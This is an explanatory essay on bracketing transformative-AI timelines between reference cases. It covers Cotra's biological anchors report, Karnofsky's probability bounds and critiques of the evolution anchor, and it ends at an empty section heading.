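# Bracketing AI Timelines Between Reference Cases: How the Method Works and What It Assumes

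## What does it mean to bracket an AI timeline between reference cases?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, usually given as probabilities by year. Nobody knows how to calculate the date directly, so forecasters often set limits on it by comparing the future of AI with something that has already happened. One argument is that training an AI that could transform the world will take more computation than one human brain performs from birth to adulthood, but less than all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. If computing keeps getting cheaper at a known rate, forecasters can estimate when each of those amounts will become affordable, and such an AI should arrive between the two dates.

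The figures in this bracket come from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. She estimated that growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that evolution took about 10⁴¹, so the bracket spans 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of her probability lay between the two, and her median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, treats the report as the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but no longer finds a timeline centred on the 2050s plausible. It puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

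The "TAI" in Cotra's title stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to her report by the research group Epoch AI, points out that she asked the narrower question of when a developer could afford to train one model whose many copies would together have that effect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A system that automated most scientific research but could do little else might be transformative without being AGI. In a 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser defined another target, his version of "high-level machine intelligence", as a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of American occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He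 complained that few forecasters define their target nearly as closely, which makes their dates hard to compare.

Forecasters also bracket takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI, or its effect on the economy, moves from one stated level to a much higher one. They reason the same way, but use industrial revolutions and wartime factories for comparison instead of brains.

### Where the method comes from

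People were forecasting by comparison long before they applied the method to AI. In the 1960s NASA funded a group of scholars to study what the arrival of the railways could teach about the social effects of spaceflight. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the results as *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), subtitled "An Exploration in Historical Analogy". By 1972 Joseph Martino's textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decisionmaking* included analogy as a forecasting method alongside trend extrapolation.

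Work of that sort usually examined one or two past cases closely. Psychologists instead counted many cases and worried less about the details of each. This practice goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report on the biases in people's predictions and how to correct them. Kahneman and Tversky observed that any serious forecast contains a good deal of guesswork, even when a mathematical model produces the number, and that many technological forecasts are simply the opinions of experts. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) described decision makers who treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. These people take the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as its plan and foreseeable obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases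 turned out.

In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only which city she lives in. The sensible guess is the average for women in that city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you adjust upwards from that average. The women of the city are the reference class, meaning a set of cases similar enough to yield a typical value or a frequency. Kahneman claimed only that a well-chosen class indicates "where the ballpark is".

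In 2005, the American Planning Association encouraged its members to add reference class forecasting to their usual methods, as *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, built a database of them that the people in charge of London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram used to adjust their cost estimates, according to the textbook chapter *The outside view*.

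There are no earlier arrivals of AGI to use as data. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) opens with someone's claim that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He argued that reference class forecasting needs a decent sample of closely similar cases, whereas an analogy can use a few loosely similar ones. He had also noticed people applying the phrase "outside view" to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even reluctance to believe anything that sounds like science fiction. He listed Cotra's model among both the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view. He worried that people were giving weaker methods credibility that only a stronger one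 had earned. Some readers of the essay still used the two terms to distinguish reasoning from patterns from reasoning from mechanisms, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the label as evidence.

By Kokotajlo's standard, the human brain and natural evolution are reference cases, meaning single known examples, rather than a reference class. We can't estimate a frequency from a single example, but we can still derive a bound from it using a different kind of argument.

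### Existence proofs, limit claims and frequencies

Suppose an engineer sends a radio signal to a station on the Moon and receives an automatic reply three seconds later. This is an existence proof that three seconds is enough. In general, if something happened with a given amount, that amount is sufficient. An existence proof sets an upper limit on the requirement but doesn't show how much lower it might be. From this reply alone, the engineer can't rule out that a better transmitter would bring the reply back in one second.

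To rule that out, the engineer needs physics. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. This is a limit claim, a claim that nothing can do the thing faster or with less, and no number of three-second replies would have established it. If the engineer has also recorded a hundred exchanges, and 95 of the replies came within four seconds, the next one will probably come within four seconds too. This second argument gives a frequency bound, which concerns how often something happens, so a reply after five seconds would not refute it.

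Evolution provides the upper bound in the AI bracket. Cotra treats the brain as what Epoch AI calls a "proof of concept". A natural process produced general intelligence, so the computation that went into that process should be enough to produce it again. This bound holds only if the count includes everything the process used. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* stresses this condition because animals evolved in an environment that anyone repeating the process would have to supply.

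The human upbringing at the other end of the bracket is harder to interpret, because it establishes neither a second, much lower upper bound on the computation needed nor a lower bound. A brain develops from birth to adult competence on about 10²⁴ operations, but that count leaves out the structure evolution had already put in the newborn's brain, so it doesn't show that 10²⁴ operations are enough. Nor does a child's development show that a machine would need at least that many. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies two numbers with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

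Cotra based the floor on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. It took about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost around $1 million, and plenty of companies could have spent far more. If so little computation were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, one of them would already have built it, or at least something with a huge economic effect. She therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and applied no penalty above 10²⁷. Between those points, she reduced the penalty evenly with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10²⁵ kept about half its original weight. The adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the version of her model that starts from a human upbringing.

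This is a sensible argument about 2020, but it depends on how companies behave and on the assumption that they would have known how to use the computation once they had bought it. It doesn't draw on biology. It also doesn't show that 10²³ FLOP could never be enough with better methods, which a full limit claim would require.

Limit claims about dates have often had even less behind them. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that people usually list the abilities that current systems lack, imagine the shortest path to acquiring them all, and declare that the goal must be at least, say, twenty years off. He had not seen anyone use much more than gut feeling for this step, including himself when he confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because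 anything sooner needs a visible path and anything later feels overconfident. A range produced this way has no reference case at either end, even though it looks like a bracket.

Frequency bounds need a real class of cases, and they give a probability directly. Suppose, for illustration, that ambitious technologies of a certain kind have succeeded at a rate of one per hundred years of effort. The chance of at least one success in 15 years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. If the forecaster is unsure of the class and thinks the yearly rate could be from 0.5% to 2%, the 15-year chance runs from about 7% to 26%. The result depends entirely on which cases went into the class and whether AI belongs with them, not on any quantity of computation or physical limit.

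### From a quantity to a date to a probability

Bounds also differ in what they limit. "At most 10⁴¹ FLOP" limits a quantity, "affordable by 2100" limits a date, and "at least a one-in-three chance by 2100" limits a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Each step from the first statement to the last needs additional premises, which are easy to overlook.

Converting a quantity of computation into a date requires a forecast of how much developers will be able to afford. Cotra built hers from three trends, which Epoch AI summarises: the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025. Computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it is called effective compute. If algorithms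 also take 2.5 years per halving, affordable effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or one order of magnitude roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, the 17 orders of magnitude between a human upbringing and evolution would become a bracket about 43 years wide. Growth is slower in the later decades of Cotra's model, because she assumed that the fall in prices would level off after six orders of magnitude and that spending would be capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

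This gives a date by which someone could pay for the computation, but it doesn't establish that anyone would have built transformative AI by then. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes most of what sceptics say about this. The model assumes that computing power is the only serious obstacle, when developers also need researchers, experiments and some way of giving an AI an enormous number of attempts at the task. He answers that by 2100, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and would have had some 80 years to deal with the other obstacles.

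In the last step, Karnofsky turns that picture into a probability and explains how he does it. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, when the largest training runs short of repeating evolution should be affordable. On most subjects, mild surprise would mean a 60 to 65% probability of arrival by then. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. He then asks which other answers he could still sympathise with.

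| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The bounds on credence in the right-hand column are judgements. Cotra calculates the years in which a shortage of computing power stops being a good reason to expect delay, but she does not calculate the percentages. Someone who doubted that 80 years would be enough to solve the problems of data and training could accept every figure in her model and still give a credence of 20% for 2100. Karnofsky would find that answer hard to understand, but he could not show that it contradicts the model.

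An upper bound on the computation required gives a latest date for affording it. This supports a lower bound on the probability of success by that date, because any method that needs less computation would only bring success sooner. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the brute-force approach of training one giant model a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date. A lower bound on the computation required gives an earliest date, and so an upper bound on the probability of success in the years before it.

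Of the two, the floor needs fewer premises to reach a date. If nothing below a certain amount of compute can work, developers' skill makes no difference, and only a mistake about what they can afford can upset the conclusion. But the floor has to hold for methods that nobody has invented yet. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms halve the need every 2.5 years, a floor of 10²³ FLOP in 2020 falls to a quarter of that by 2025 and a sixteenth by 2030, while the amount that developers can afford keeps rising.

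## How do biological cases bound the computing power that transformative AI needs?

Cotra's six "biological anchors" estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, or with whatever researchers could work out in two to five years of trying. Each estimate is a probability distribution with a wide spread. The two at the ends of her bracket are based on a human upbringing and the whole of animal evolution, but she gave them only 15% of her probability in total. She gave 75% to the four in between, which start from the size of the brain or the genome and then apply what researchers knew in 2020 about training neural networks. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

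People have quoted Cotra's estimates since 2020. She described them as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the forum post that accompanied the report, and asked readers not to share the key graphs in isolation.

### One upbringing

The lower calculation starts with the speed of the brain. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If a firing counts as about one operation, the brain performs something like 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. This estimate is very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* cites a long study by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy that gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

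Cotra took 10¹⁵ and allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range alone would move the answer anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

She did not expect developers to match this figure, because the AI systems of the time needed far more practice than people do. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota* had about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar had about 10,000. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a rough grasp of faces and of how objects behave. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much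 to manufacture.

Cotra therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude to 10²⁷, a step she called somewhat arbitrary. She then discounted the amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10²⁸. The median of her "lifetime anchor" is thus 10,000 times the computation in an actual lifetime, with a long tail of probability far above it. She used the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ as the starting point for her forecast, not as its lower limit.

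### Six hundred million years of worms

The upper calculation needs three numbers: how long animals with neurons have existed, how many were alive at a typical moment, and how much computation each one did. Cotra dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the typical animal she chose the nematode, a tiny worm. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she credited each worm with 10⁴ FLOP a second. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she took the middle:

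10⁴ FLOP per second × 10²¹ animals × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The total changes little if we count people instead of worms, though worms are an odd stand-in for humanity's ancestors. Seven billion people, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together perform 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the 10²⁵ performed by nematodes. People did not exist for almost all of the period, while the population of very small animals has probably stayed about the same.

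Cotra left the median of this anchor at 10⁴¹, although she thought researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations or testing more clearly for the abilities they wanted. She also knew that her estimate omitted some things, such as the forerunners of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. She called leaving the median unchanged "an easy fudge" to make up for these omissions. She did skew the distribution to give substantial probability to much smaller amounts of computation.

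### What a brain-sized network would cost to train

For the three anchors that carry most of the weight, Cotra stopped counting what nature had used. She asked what it would cost to train a network of about the brain's size with existing methods, and used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. For a language model, a subjective second covers about three or four words. H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and D is the number of examples.

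She set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineered systems are usually somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. D depends on the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Networks in 2020 performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they ran, and a model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. A model with an F of 10¹⁶ would therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

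Judging from existing networks, the number of examples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. In a worked example, Cotra used D = 1,700 × P⁰·⁸, where D is the number of examples and P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter.

The remaining variable, H, is the "effective horizon length", which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. It is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a slot machine, where the answer comes in a second, and with starting a company, where it might take ten years.

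Cotra had an evolutionary reason to expect long horizons. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers would probably have to train this ability into a model rather than program it by hand. Natural selection produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so telling a better learner from a worse one might take about as long in training.

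She also saw possible ways around the problem. People could grade a model's intermediate steps without waiting for the final result. Developers could train a model on short pieces of reasoning and string them together, or a skill learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought even the most important tasks would turn out to have short horizons.

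Cotra responded by splitting the possible horizon lengths into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Putting the middle of each range into the formula, with the central values above, gives about 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra ran the calculation on whole distributions, and her medians were lower, at 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

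She applied the same formula to a model nobody had yet built, one that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Assuming an hour per example and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. This is weak support for the formula, since a flaw in the whole approach would also explain the failure, but the estimate was consistent with what AI could not yet do in 2020.

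The genome anchor keeps the formula's brain-like speed and long horizon but replaces 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, not through all possible brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a system soon, and the video game example was evidence against the hypothesis. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if the hypothesis were right, a mouse-like game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and someone would probably have made one. Genome size is also a doubtful measure of intelligence, since, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a person's.

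### How Cotra weighted the anchors

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
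| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No biological case | None | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's report. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and gives their medians as 10³² and 10³⁷. Other summaries repeat one version or the other. The differences are small compared with the spread of each distribution.

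Cotra chose several of the weights by starting with the highest anchor and working down. She first estimated a 90% chance that the computation of evolution, or some smaller amount, would be enough. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution performed in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also noted that the evolution anchor is almost twenty orders of magnitude above what anyone could afford in 2020. Experts who doubted machine learning had almost never considered a training run of that size, so their doubts were little evidence about whether it would work.

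Next she gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon amount of computing power, or less, would be enough. This was her "naive default", because it assumes a network somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary scaling and no shortcuts. She assigned the 10% difference between this answer and the previous one to the evolution anchor.

At the low end, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, both because of the evidence from AlphaStar's training cost and because the anchor implied that world economic growth could jump from about 3% a year to 30% with no intermediate stage. She gave the short-horizon anchor 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the computing power used in training. She thought the medium horizon most likely, since a few of the shortcuts might reduce the time needed to test an ability from months to hours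 or days. The 15% for long horizons was the remainder of the 80%.

When the anchors' weights are added in the table's order, the total passes one half within the medium-horizon anchor. The median forecast therefore depends mainly on a judgement about how long training examples need to be. The anchors based on a human upbringing and on evolution have little influence on it.

Cotra also described how far she thought a reasonable person's probabilities could differ from hers. She thought someone could defend a 25% chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough, but she couldn't see the case for 50%. She could understand someone putting the chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough near one third, but not much lower.

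### From operations to years

Cotra used three trends to convert a computing requirement into a date, and her reasons for them varied in strength. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about twenty times all the money in the world.

The price of computing had recently been halving only every three or four years, but Cotra expected promising new chips to bring back the older pace of about 2.5 years. For algorithms, she began with a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace for transformative AI because researchers can more easily make progress on a narrow task with a clear score. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, records that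 Cotra considered the price forecast the least robust in her report, especially after 2040, and that she had spent very little time on the algorithm forecast.

Cotra extended the recent trend in spending to a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending doubles more slowly as it nears its ceiling of 1% of GDP.

Cotra based her spending ceiling of 1% of GDP on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*, that project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme. One per cent would be about $300 billion today. Cotra therefore allowed a single training run a larger share of national output than either programme took in its most expensive year. This part of the forecast also relies on reference cases, but the comparison is loose. Although the two government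 programmes show that a country can spend nearly this much on one technical goal, they don't establish that a profitable industry would stop at 1%.

A rough calculation shows how the three trends combine. It assumes that prices halve every 2.5 years from 2020 and that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years. It also assumes that spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 until it reaches 1% of US GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

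| Year | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP bought | Equivalent in 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | $45 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 2060 | $690 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁷ |

Comparing the last column with the anchors shows that developers can afford the short-horizon median by 2036 and the medium-horizon median before 2050. By 2060, the compute they can afford is within a factor of about two of the long-horizon median.

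Even with spending at its ceiling, what developers can do still grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year in this sketch. Halving the ceiling would therefore delay every later date by little more than a year, and cutting it to a tenth would delay them by about four years. The same growth explains why enormous uncertainty about computation produces a fairly modest range of dates. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than expected, the date comes about 13 years later. Astral Codex Ten noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 and found the agreement suspicious. Exponential growth would produce at least some of that agreement from almost any set of requirements in the middle of the range.

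To turn the affordable amount of compute into a probability, Cotra multiplied each anchor's weight by the share of its distribution at or below that amount. An anchor whose median has just become affordable contributes half its weight. In the rough version for 2050, the medium-horizon anchor contributes a little over 15 percentage points. The three anchors that require less compute contribute most of their combined 35 points, and the two that require the most add a few more.

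Epoch AI reports that her full calculation gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also assumed that nobody will build transformative AI this century if it needs more computation than the evolution anchor allows, an assumption she called somewhat conservative. She thought the model probably gave too high a chance for the next few years, since it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and too low a chance for the distant future, because researchers would have had time to find a different route.

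To test how much the answer depends on the inputs, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, assumed a slower fall in prices and faster algorithmic progress, and changed the weights. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

Hadshar used forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Their median forecasts implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years. With these inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median near 2090, mostly because of the slow growth in spending.

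The tournament result is the more informative one because it kept Cotra's biological estimates unchanged. Someone can accept all six anchors and still arrive at a date forty years later than Cotra's by disagreeing about spending and chips. But the superforecasters' inputs deserve less confidence than hers, because they expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and one had already cost more by 2023.

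### Karnofsky's bounds on belief

The inputs are so open to argument that a median of 2050 is hard to defend as a best guess, and Karnofsky did not defend it as one. In 2021 he contrasted Cotra's model, which leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so "pinpoint" a value. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one huge training run. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, then attract money and data and take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate enough research to transform the world.

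He valued the model because it implied that, once computation is plentiful, anyone who still expects a long delay has to name another obstacle that could hold researchers up for decades. The ranges of probability he could sympathise with rest on this argument, though his reasons differ from date to date.

For 2036, he thought a probability below 10% was too low because Cotra had described concrete ways developers could afford enough computation by then. Some AI researchers he knew also thought the giant training runs in her analysis were unnecessary, and profitable AI products might attract investment that made the next products better. He went no higher than 50% because every story he had heard for transformative AI by 2036 required several uncertain things to go right. If the crucial tasks have long horizons, affordable computation will fall nearly seven orders of magnitude short, at 10³¹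 against the 10³⁸ required (see the table above). Fifteen years might also be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach to AI in that time.

He wrote that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had 40 years to work on everything else. About 40 years also separate his essay from the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. He could understand someone who thought 40 years was too short, but if they put the probability of transformative AI by then below 25%, he would want to know what obstacle they had in mind. He thought a probability above 75% was too confident for an event so far off that did not feel close.

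He based his floor of one third for 2100 on the length of time involved. Eighty years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote, and he described the date as about as far ahead as he could tell a reasonable story, "and then some". His only stated reason for the upper limit of 90% was that this sort of thing is hard to forecast.

The case for 2100 also rests on the prediction that developers will by then be able to repeat the computation of evolution, which depends heavily on better algorithms. If hardware prices level off as Cotra assumed and spending reaches its ceiling, a developer in 2100 could buy about 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ FLOP. To match evolution's 10⁴¹, algorithms would have to make up the other five or six orders of magnitude. Halving the computation required every three years would supply eight orders of magnitude in eighty years, but Epoch AI notes that Cotra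 also capped the total improvement, at a level that varied by anchor. The strongest claim about the end of the century therefore depends on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on.

Karnofsky's lower limits depend much more on the biological cases than his upper limits do. He could set lower limits of 25% and one third because the anchors suggested that computation would stop being scarce. The upper limits of 75% and 90% come from caution about distant events and would be much the same without the biological cases. Only the 50% upper limit for 2036 draws directly on an anchor, since it depends partly on how far out of reach the long-horizon requirement would be.

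Karnofsky wanted the bounds to help decide how seriously to take the possibility that this will be the most important century in history. A floor of one third by 2100 is enough for that, but it helps much less with planning for 2036 or 2060 in particular. A person could stay within the ranges for both years while giving transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving by 2036 and no chance of arriving between 2036 and 2060.

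## Does the computation done by evolution set a real upper bound?

The upper end of Cotra's bracket has a better argument behind it than the lower end. It goes like this:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence, in the form of human beings.
2. We can count the computation that evolution used, and it comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
3. Engineers with that much computation could do at least as well as evolution did.
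4. So a general intelligence takes no more than about 10⁴¹ FLOP to build.

The fourth statement follows from the first three, but Cotra did not treat it as certain. Half of the 10% probability she gave the evolution anchor lies above 10⁴¹. Together with the 10% she reserved for even larger requirements, that gives at least a 15% chance that the "upper bound" is too low.

### One planet's luck

The first premise is weak because evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that the same amount of computation would usually be enough, just as a lottery winner's single ticket doesn't show how many tickets you should buy. Only a planet where evolution produced intelligence has anyone on it to estimate that computation. Even if intelligence evolves on just one suitable planet in a billion billion, people on that planet will look back on a history just like ours. With odds that low, an engineer who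 repeated the process once would probably not produce intelligence.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main criticisms of the figure, including Ege Erdil's attempt to estimate the size of this selection effect. Erdil used the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰, after roughly six "hard steps" that are each very unlikely in the time available. An engineer could overcome those odds by running one long simulation of evolution instead of 10²⁰ short ones. With six hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises roughly with the sixth power of the time allowed, so a run 2,000 times longer is about 10²⁰ times likelier to succeed. With only three, the run would have to be about five million times longer for the same gain. Erdil concluded that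 the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

Erdil also gave a reason for making no correction. The abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have appeared within the last 10 million years, whereas evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago. That would make the final stretch to human intelligence fairly easy. But a step 300 million years ago falls within the 600 million years that Cotra counted, so anyone starting again from the first neurons would have to get through that step.

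Crows and octopuses are better evidence against extreme luck. Their intelligence evolved separately, from a common ancestor that probably had a nervous system like a flatworm's, so intelligence at that level arose more than once. But the rare step may have been the one from a crow's intelligence to a person's, or the earlier one that produced the flatworm's nervous system.

### A brain needs a world

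The forecaster Nuño Sempere accepted that rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as people, but he did not accept Cotra's estimate of the computation required, which counted the work done by neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses and touches, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animal's surroundings. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, likewise needs a simulated board as well as a network. A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate, but Sempere did not know how much an evolving ecosystem would take. The possibilities ranged from the video game *Minecraft*, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, to a whole planet simulated in as much detail as weather models use.

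Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running *Minecraft*'s hardware for a billion years would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and that simulating the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are tiny next to 10⁴¹. But *Minecraft* is a game and the other simulation covers only air, so neither figure is much of a guide to how much computation it would take to simulate a living planet.

Daniel Kokotajlo came at the problem from the other side and asked how detailed a world you could add without changing the total. The neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP for every simulated second, so another 4 × 10²⁴ would disappear in the rounding. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives:

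4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per square metre

A plot ten metres square would have 10¹² FLOP a second, roughly the power of a high-end graphics card. Kokotajlo thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. An engineer could also simulate a smaller planet with more habitable land, or use less compute on places without animals.

The same budget looks much smaller when divided among the animals. Each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms would get about 4,000 FLOP a second for its surroundings. Giving every worm the computing power of even a modest graphics card would raise the whole estimate by six or seven orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to divide the budget among ten billion human-sized animals, which could each have nearly photorealistic surroundings. That choice fits poorly with the original count, which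 takes the worm as our typical ancestor. It seems odd to simulate that ancestor's neurons but not anything they responded to.

Others have tried to avoid the problem by counting something more basic than neurons. A blogger called Meandering Moose pointed out that evolution works on DNA, and so proposed simulating living things down to the atom. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds at one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt thought the factor of a million was arbitrary and the rate of operations far too low. Even as it stands, a limit of 10⁶⁰ FLOP is too high to be useful to forecasters.

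Erdil started from energy instead. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the budget by that minimum gives at most 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then lowered this figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, because an arithmetic operation needs hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the physical minimum, the Earth is warmer than the first calculation assumed, and most of the energy never went into evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation using the efficiency of the human brain and the human body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

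The agreement is mildly reassuring about the neurons, but it doesn't settle Sempere's objection. An energy budget limits how much computation nature did, but simulating a natural process on a computer can take far more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge.

They had set out to answer Sempere, and spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up partly because they saw that success would defeat the purpose. Estimating the computation for a smaller, simpler world means guessing how little evolution might have needed, instead of relying on how much it actually used.

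### What a factor of a million does to the forecast

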